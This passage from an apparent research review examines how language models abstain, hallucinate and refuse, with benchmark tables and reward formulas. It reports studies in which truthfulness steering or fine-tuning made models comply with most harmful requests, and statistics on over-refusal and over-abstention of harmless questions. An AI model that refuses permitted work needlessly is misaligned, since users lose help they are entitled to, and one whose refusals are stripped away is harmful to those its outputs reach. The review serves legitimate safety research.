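A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in wrong abstentions. We would expect this if the models' thresholds for answering were so low that raising them blocked few good answers. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, at least within the Llama family from 8 to 405 billion parameters. But the benchmark mostly tests whether a model detects a problem with the question. A larger model's additional factual knowledge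 is of little help when the question leaves out a detail that only the user could supply, such as the weight of their dog.

### Answers about real people, places and works

A test of factual knowledge shows larger differences between models. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen Wikidata entries, many of them obscure, with three specific facts about each. For the actor Robin Williams, for example, a model had to give his occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic filter, which agreed with human judgement 79% of the time, first sorted the replies into abstentions, replies that broadly matched the entry's description and replies that didn't.

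The table shows eight of the models. Some figures are calculated from the published rates, so rows may not add up to exactly 100%.

| Model | Matched the description | Didn't match | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22.2% | 21.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.1% | 21.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.5% | 3.9% | 49.7% |
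| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0% | 6.6% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56.6% | 6.5% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 7.4% | 10.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B matched the description equally often, but Llama hallucinated about half as much because it declined when Gemma guessed. Meta's factuality stage may partly explain this, though the two models differ in many other ways. Even in the replies that matched, both models got about half of the requested facts wrong or left them out.

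This comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model can abstain without withholding correct answers. Llama may have recognised more of the entries than Gemma did and declined some that it could have described. Robertson and colleagues didn't check what the models would have said if they hadn't declined, so the benchmark can't measure over-abstention directly.

The two small OpenAI models show the trade-off more clearly. GPT-5 mini gave far fewer mismatched replies than GPT-4.1 mini, but also far fewer matching ones. It declined selectively. If GPT-4.1 mini had declined half of the questions at random, about 39% of its replies would have matched and 11% would not, both worse than GPT-5 mini's results. Frequent abstention doesn't guarantee reliable answers, however. GPT-oss-20B declined more than half of the questions, and about half of the replies it attempted still failed to match the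 description.

Better models can also avoid the trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 had the same share of mismatched replies as Claude Sonnet 4 but declined fewer questions and gave more matching replies. GPT-5 gave more matching replies and fewer mismatched ones than GPT-4.1 mini. Much of this is probably because the better models know the answers to more questions. A model can improve this way without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know.

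### Results from 2026

Reports on newer models often count correct, wrong and declined answers separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100 difficult factual questions. The model answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 41% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. But it was unsure about 12.9% and got the other 27% wrong, so when it didn't have the right answer, it was still about twice as likely to give a wrong one as to say it was unsure.

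Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a similar profile on AA-Omniscience, an independent test of factual knowledge. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first for accuracy but 15th for how often it avoided a wrong answer when it failed to give a correct one. The second measure partly rewards over-abstention, because a model improves its score by declining questions it could have answered. In the example with 1,000 questions, the strict model with the weaker signal gives a wrong answer in 11% of the cases where it doesn't give a correct one. With the sharper signal, it makes no more errors but declines fewer questions it could have answered, so the figure rises to 14%.

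Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes what looks like a change in the threshold for answering. On factual questions without access to search, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the two models otherwise gave the same answers, about half of the additional ones must have been right, because the net score barely changed. A model maximises this score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The threshold should be higher if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as it might with a medical dose.

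## Do changes to truthfulness spill over into safety refusals, and the other way round?

If hallucination and safety refusal depend on the same parts of a model, changing one should change the other. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2026) report in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that editing a model to make it more truthful also made it comply with more harmful requests. If the model used a shared decision to decline, we might instead expect greater care about facts to strengthen refusals. Son and colleagues' study supports that expectation, because training models to abstain made two of the three refuse more harmless requests.

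### Truthfulness edits that weaken refusals

Mahmoud and colleagues applied two existing methods for increasing truthfulness to the chat version of Llama 3 8B. Inference-time intervention (ITI) finds attention heads linked to truthful answers and shifts their activity toward truthfulness while the model writes. TruthX uses an autoencoder to find a "truthful" direction and shifts the model's activations along it. Both methods improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

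The researchers also applied ITI to Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The edited models complied with 9% to 26% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset and 8% to 24% of those in StrongReject. The comparison leaves out the unedited Llama 2 models, so it doesn't show how much of this compliance ITI caused.

A third edit gives clearer evidence. Researchers trained a very small add-on to Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers, which produced a single direction for hallucination. They then steered the model along this direction or away from it.

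| Push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 towards hallucination | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 away | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 away | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 away | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 away | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Truthfulness rose by 12 percentage points at the strongest setting, but the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Most of the drop in refusals began between strengths of 2 and 3, which could mean that the model crossed a threshold for refusing or that the edit had started to break the model.

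This edit seems to have damaged the model, since two of the three sample replies published for it open with the garbled words "I'm't" and "I'm'd". In another example, the unedited model refuses a question about race and crime, but the "truthful" reply gives crime rates for six groups. All six rates contain the digits 44, which suggests that the model made them up. In that case, the loss of a refusal seems to have produced a hallucination.

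### Heads said to carry both signals

Mahmoud and colleagues explain the trade-off by arguing that some attention heads carry information about both hallucination and refusal. To find the heads involved in hallucination, they switched off one head at a time and measured how the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed:

influence = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer)

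If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, the head's influence is 0.4. The head supports the wrong answer, so it counts as a hallucination head. The test used 800 TruthfulQA questions. A second run used 157 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply, to find refusal heads.

The two groups of heads overlapped, and the truthfulness edit weakened both. When the researchers switched off the top 20 overlapping heads in the unedited model and increased the relative contribution of heads that don't support refusal, the model complied with more harmful requests.

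This shows that the heads matter for refusal, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose them partly for that reason. To show that the heads have two roles, the researchers would also need to find that switching off the same 20 reduces hallucination, but they report only the effect on refusals. They also didn't compare the result with switching off 20 random heads.

The overlap is hard to interpret. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random lists of 150 would share about 22. The 157 harmful requests were all ones that the model had stopped refusing after the truthfulness edit, which favours heads that the edit affects. Both tests also asked the model to choose between options A and B, so some of the shared heads may simply help it answer multiple-choice questions.

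Even if the heads have both roles, they may have little to do with the knowledge boundary. Mahmoud and colleagues define hallucination as giving false information despite having access to the correct facts, so their account concerns knowledge the model has but doesn't express. They also never measure abstention.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that training suppresses the same hallucination heads to improve accuracy, and that this weakens refusal.

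Their remedy uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the two signals. They identify features that contribute to refusals and features that contribute to wrong answers, then keep only the refusal features that don't appear in both groups. These features span a subspace S. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each update g that lies in this subspace:

g' = g − (projection of g onto S)

For example, if S is the first axis of a two-dimensional space, an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The model can still learn from the second component, but the update no longer changes the model along the refusal axis.

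They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on harmless commonsense questions. The table shows the model's average accuracy on seven tasks, its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and its compliance with harmful requests.

| Training | Average accuracy | TruthfulQA | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
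| Standard fine-tuning | 68.7% | 34.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| LoRA with refusal features protected | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the model's existing weights. Compared with ordinary LoRA, the remedy restored refusals but lowered accuracy by about one point. Mahmoud and colleagues claim a gain of 19 points over standard fine-tuning, but they calculate it from an average of 56.2% for standard fine-tuning. The seven scores they published for standard fine-tuning average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6 points.

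The remedy made a much larger difference when 10% of the training examples were harmful. After ordinary LoRA training, compliance was 55% on AdvBench and 58% on StrongReject. The remedy reduced these rates to 4% and 2%. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left compliance at 40% and 23%, so the choice of features matters.

These results support protecting refusal features as a remedy more than they support the explanation that fine-tuning damages those features through heads shared with hallucination. Protecting the features should help even if the damage happens in some other way. The table also fits poorly with a trade-off between truthfulness and refusal. Standard fine-tuning weakened refusals the most without making the model more truthful, and LoRA weakened them while slightly reducing truthfulness.

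### Is the damage specific to truthfulness?

Weakened refusals could be a side effect of disturbing the model. The usual control would be an equally large edit that leaves truthfulness unchanged, such as steering in a random direction or towards a different writing style. If truthfulness and refusal are specifically linked, this edit should weaken refusals less. Researchers could also push the model equally hard towards hallucination, because general damage should weaken refusals whichever way the model is pushed, while a shared axis should weaken them in only one direction. Mahmoud and colleagues did not compare against an unrelated edit, and they pushed towards hallucination only mildly.

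Other studies show that unrelated changes can weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering models to write in JSON, a data format, made them refuse fewer harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than when they were steered to be compliant. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), training Qwen2.5 32B to detect when its activations had been altered raised its compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench from 1% to 23%, even without steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised compliance from 4% to 42%.

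In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether truthfulness is special. They steered three models with five methods to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or remove refusal, then measured the effects on other behaviours. The table gives the typical size of each change, calculated as a root mean square.

| Purpose of steering | Behaviour measured | Typical change (percentage points) |
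|---|---|---|
| Reduce hallucination | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 |
| Reduce bias | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.7 |
| Remove refusal | Hallucination | 3.2 |
| Remove refusal | Bias | 2.8 |
| Remove refusal | Social behaviours, such as flattery | 12.9 |

Steering against hallucination affected refusals only slightly more than steering against bias did. Removing refusal affected hallucination about as much as it affected bias, and far less than it affected social behaviours. These results are evidence against a special link between hallucination and refusal in these models.

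The evidence has two weaknesses. Steering often barely reduced hallucination, so there may have been little change to spill over. Siu and colleagues also discarded edits that changed the models' output too much on ordinary prompts, which would exclude much of the general damage. When they replaced this filter with a rule that applied steering only to certain prompts, steering Llama 3.1 8B against one kind of hallucination did weaken its refusals.

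### Repetitive safety data and false refusals

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) attributes these false refusals partly to repetitive training data. Safety datasets pair many different harmful prompts with similar apologies, so a model may learn to give the apology too readily.

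They measured this repetition using entropy, which is higher when a text uses many words with similar frequency, and the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Replies in the dataset | Word entropy | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 9.18 | 4.8% |
| Tülu 3 (safety) | 10.05 | 10.3% |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 11.11 | 15.2% |
| Tülu 3 (general) | 12.05 | 20.5% |

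An entropy of 9.18 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 580 equally common words, and 12.05 bits to choosing among about 4,200. The paper's headline figures for safety data, an entropy of 9.18 and 4.8% distinct sequences, come from WildJailbreak, the most repetitive dataset. All three safety datasets are less varied than the general data, but their averages are higher than WildJailbreak's figures, at 10.1 for entropy and 10.1% for distinct sequences.

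Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on mixtures with different proportions of safety data. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data. Something other than this safety data causes most of the false refusals, since the rate was already 63% without it. The experiment also varied the amount of safety data rather than its repetitiveness. A direct test of repetitiveness would keep the number of refusals fixed and vary their wording.

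To study the change inside the model, they collected residual-stream vectors from every layer at the last token of each prompt. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors vary most, then compared one of these directions with its counterpart in the model trained without safety data. The cosine similarity fell from 1 to 0.85 at 40% safety data and 0.75 at 100%. In a separate comparison, the similarity was 0.84 for a model trained only on safety data and above 0.98 for models trained on general data, so the shift isn't just a general effect of changing the data. The shift accompanies false refusals but may not cause them.

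Their remedy adds a term to the training loss, based on how much the middle-layer activations vary along each main direction:

added loss = −(variation along the k largest directions) / (total variation)

If the variation along three directions is 6, 3 and 1, and k is 1, the added loss is −0.6, the negative of the largest direction's share. Raising that share to 0.8 would lower the loss to −0.8, so minimizing the loss favors concentrating the variation in a few directions. Yet Liu and colleagues blame such concentration for false refusals and describe their remedy in the abstract as a penalty on it. Because the formula does the opposite, the remedy's success can't confirm that concentration causes false refusals.

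The remedy worked well on the 1B model. Its score for answering harmless XSTest requests rose from 51% to 86%, and its scores on four safety tests each rose by 10 or 11 points. The model apparently became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since becoming more willing to answer everything wouldn't have improved both. Its MMLU score stayed at 42%. The study didn't measure hallucination or abstention, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more willing to answer questions beyond its knowledge.

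### Abstention before and after safety training

Few studies measure abstention or hallucination before and after safety training. The closest is by Son and colleagues, who found that safety training alone made three models decline more trivia questions. They didn't compare this with training on an equal amount of unrelated data.

Other studies follow models through several stages of training that cover more than safety. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 sensitive questions, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model declined to answer 9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after preference training and 36% after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give didn't become less accurate when measured against human surveys.

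Across the models, the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options just before refusing matched the surveys slightly better than the answers they gave freely (0.718 versus 0.690). A refusal can therefore hide information the model has, and counting it as abstention would make the model appear to know less than it does.

Results across training stages also suggest that refusal and abstention can move in opposite directions. Zahraei and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between sensitive and ordinary questions widened at each stage in both the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, including the final reinforcement learning stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly reduced abstention in Tülu 3. A single threshold for declining to answer couldn't easily produce both changes. But the two studies used different questions, and Zahraei and colleagues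 counted any reply without a rating as a refusal, including "As an AI...".

General instruction tuning can cause over-abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three recent models on true-or-false logic problems. Adding "Unknown" as an option reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and replacing it with a random word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect. The paper traced this over-abstention to instruction tuning. When the option was removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. If they guessed at random on the problems they couldn't solve, they could solve only about a third of these, so many of the abstentions may have been justified.

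Scoring makes such comparisons harder. *SEAT* (2025) used human judges because searching replies for set phrases may not distinguish real abstentions from generic refusals. After safety training, a model might reply "I can't help with that" to a question about an invented novelist. A phrase search could count this as improved abstention even if the model had only become more likely to refuse.

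## How could a model be trained to answer only when it knows?

For a model to answer only when it knows, training has to reward abstaining more than a probable mistake, and the model needs a signal of which answers are probable mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the best-known argument about rewards in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how people grade models. They published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

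### Why guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. As with the usual reward in reinforcement learning, a guess therefore never scores worse on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies out of 10, but its rubric could give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a fair reply containing hallucinations a 5 or 6.

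Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5 mini declined just 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, overtaking o4-mini at 20.2%. If its other answers stayed the same, GPT-5 mini got only about 9% of the newly attempted questions right, so it had originally declined few questions that it would have answered correctly.

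Grading explains why hallucinations persist, but Kalai and colleagues trace their origin to pretraining. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are weakly calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable after further training, because a model can abstain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

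### Stating the price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a confidence target t, a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore gains from answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

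With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip.) A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect

0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess has an expected score of +0.6. A target of 0.5 makes the penalty 1, and a target of 0.9 makes it 9.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, and doing this in existing benchmarks rather than only in specialised hallucination tests. A single model can then do well under every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does better under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains does better under others.

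They tested this on SimpleQA with a check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores without and with the check.

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
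| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score under ordinary grading, so a developer who cares about benchmarks has a reason to leave it out. It raises every score with a stated penalty of 1. The middle column is less informative because there the check picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.

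The models also abstained more as the stated target rose, in all but one case. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining everything. At a penalty of 3, the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not enough if it overestimates its chance of being right.

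### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that models with web search still need to abstain, because search sometimes finds nothing conclusive and ordinary grading still rewards a guess when that happens. Search also can't find some facts, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public.

A more serious objection is that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt mentions penalties and guess otherwise. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without stated rules are closer to real use. They suggest that such tests could measure whether a model abstains more readily when a wrong answer would do more harm. Making up a lift's weight limit, for example, does more harm than making up the meaning of an acronym.

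Grading every answer as right, wrong or an abstention is also crude. "Sometime in autumn" may be a better reply to a question about a birthday than a precise guess or "I don't know", but a grader has to put it in one of those three categories. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this too, and defend the scheme as an improvement on two categories.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is harder to show that benchmarks cause hallucinations in released models. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, so OpenAI was evidently willing to release a model that loses points under accuracy-based grading, which counts every abstention against it. The argument applies more directly to reinforcement learning, where the score is the reward used to update the model.

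### Three rewards instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule above with a target of 0.5. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several replies to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

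Training makes replies with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the group's average, more likely. Suppose a group has one correct answer, two wrong ones and one abstention. The rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.25, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With two correct answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is +0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. In general, this reward favours abstaining on questions where the model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones.

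Wei and colleagues trained a model on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and also tested it on three sets it hadn't trained on. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from memory, followed by the percentage it got wrong. It declined to answer the rest.

| Questions | Original model | Rewarded only for correct answers | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
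| CRAG | 40.1 / 44.5 | 42.8 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 43.9 / 49.2 | 47.4 / 52.6 | 43.8 / 30.9 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 53.9 | 40.2 / 59.8 | 33.2 / 18.9 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 64.7 | 16.4 / 83.6 | 8.2 / 16.0 |

The three-way reward removed between a third and three quarters of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by at most about two points. The effect carried over to new questions, although it was weakest on Natural Questions. Qwen2.5 7B lost more accuracy, with correct answers falling from 22.7% to 18.6% on average over the four sets, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

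Over-abstention is probably worse than the comparison with the original model suggests. The model rewarded only for correct answers got 4 to 8 points more right than the model trained with the three-way reward. On MuSiQue, the three-way model got only half as many right. Some of the extra correct answers are lucky guesses, but the three-way model could probably have given others.

The three-way model was trained on factual questions, but its training transferred well to mathematics. It declined 2.7% of the GSM8K word problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model's 83.0%. Refusal-aware fine-tuning on the same factual questions made the model decline 91% of the GSM8K problems.

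### What the abstention reward controls

If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability of being right, is greater than (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a on CRAG, this time giving Llama retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied target | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
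| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for declining to answer, but their main measure is correct answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains the model to maximize. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the model trained with 0.5 would score 3.1 per hundred questions and the one trained with 0 would score −1.6.

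The table also shows the familiar tradeoff of a stricter threshold, which reduces right answers along with wrong ones. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by about one point. Raising it again reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by six.

Rewarding a model for abstaining can't help much if the model has no usable signal of whether it knows the answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, a 2-billion-parameter Granite model never abstained on medical multiple-choice questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, and always abstained when it was 0.3. At −0.25, it declined 7% of the questions, which lowered its correct answers by 2.7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 4.4. It would have done almost as well by declining questions at random. Qwen3-4B was better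 at choosing which questions to decline. With a reward of 0.3, it declined 41% of them, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

### The abstention trap

Three-way rewards can also push a model into declining every question. *KARL* traces this to groups of replies that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. In these groups abstaining always earns the higher reward, so the model abstains more often, including on questions it could have learned to answer. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and learning stops. In one run with small batches, Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% abstention.

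Faulty grading can also teach a model to decline too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with a rule-based check, their model answered no CRAG questions correctly and declined about 96% of them. A plausible reason is that the check often marked correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so answering earned less reward on average than declining.

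*KARL* avoids this problem by making the reward depend on whether any reply in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers get a reward of 1, while wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. Training starts with a stage that rewards only correct answers on half of the questions, so that the model first learns to use what it knows. When this stage applied that rule to every question, the model stopped abstaining completely and never started again, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

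This rule has a lower implied target than the reward in *TruthRL*. Suppose the model writes eight replies and the other seven all attempt an answer. Abstaining pays only if all seven are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − p)⁷, so answering is better when

p > (1 − p)⁷

This holds when p is above about 0.2. In such a group, the model should guess even if its estimated chance of being right is only 25%.

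The next table compares the two rewards on Llama 3.1 8B. *KARL* trained both models on Natural Questions. The first three columns give the percentages right and wrong. The last two estimate the separation between known and unknown questions and the threshold for answering, using the earlier method. These estimates are rough because they take the number of "known" questions to be the number that a model trained only for accuracy got right.

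| Questions | Original model | Three-way reward | *KARL* | Separation: three-way / *KARL* | Threshold: three-way / *KARL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 | 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 1.4 / 1.5 | 0.6 / 0.3 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8 / 43.9 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 1.4 / 1.7 | 1.2 / 0.6 |
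| ARC-c (science) | 81.7 / 18.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 | 1.0 / 1.6 | −0.2 / −0.3 |

On the first two sets, the methods separate known from unknown questions about equally well, and *KARL* gets more right mainly because it answers more readily. On the biomedical and science questions, *KARL* also separates them better, so it seems to improve transfer as well as change the threshold for answering.

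*KARL* presents its method as reducing hallucinations while maintaining high accuracy. The trained Llama model was more accurate than the original on Natural Questions and the biomedical questions, but its accuracy fell by about four points on TriviaQA and two on ARC-c. Training for accuracy alone brought the model to 56.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 42.7% for *KARL*'s method. Much of that difference may come from the *KARL* model declining questions it could have answered. The three-way reward also did worse in *KARL*'s tests than in Wei and colleagues' own, where Llama lost almost no accuracy. The two teams trained on different questions, and the three-way reward seems sensitive to such choices.

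Having up-to-date information about what the model knows may matter more than judging each question separately. Wei and colleagues tried an extra reward for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed 256 times in a row, but it brought no improvement. They suggest that the labels marking these questions as unknown went out of date as the model learned. *KARL* recalculates such labels from the model's current replies. *TIAR* (2026) describes another method that adapts to the difficulty of each question during training.

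### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but trains it to state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better. A model that states 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

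Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

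Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, could also favour deliberate errors, because the logarithmic score penalises mistaken certainty without limit. An answer with an honest 50% confidence would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

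Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the supporting paragraphs, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Each cell gives the HotpotQA result first, then the average for the other six datasets.

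| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| Accuracy only, stated | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Accuracy only, separate classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
| Accuracy only, linear probe | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.10 / 0.38 |
| Accuracy and Brier score, stated | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

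The combined reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. But a model that stated 62% confidence for every answer would also have almost no calibration error, with an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24, not much worse than the combined-reward model's 0.21. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The accuracy-only model's average token probability for its answers had a slightly higher AUROC on HotpotQA, 0.72, but this fell to 0.60 on new topics, while the AUROC of the combined-reward model's stated confidence stayed at 0.68.

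Most of the improvement comes from the reward. The trained model normally writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but even without this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.09. Asking the accuracy-only model to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

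Training on mathematics instead gave a similar but weaker result. On new topics, calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.49 after accuracy-only training, and accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 52.5%. Adding a short fine-tuning stage on written examples of uncertainty analysis reduced calibration error to 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%.

These models don't abstain, so the results include no figure for over-abstention. Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates if it always answers. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence. But a developer could withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below a target. Unlike with the three-way reward, the developer could then adjust the target to the stakes without retraining the model. This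 method depends on the stated confidence being accurate on the topic in question, and an average error of 0.21 is large. If a model states 80% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, the answer passes a target of 75% and loses 0.6 points on average.

### A better signal or a better connection?

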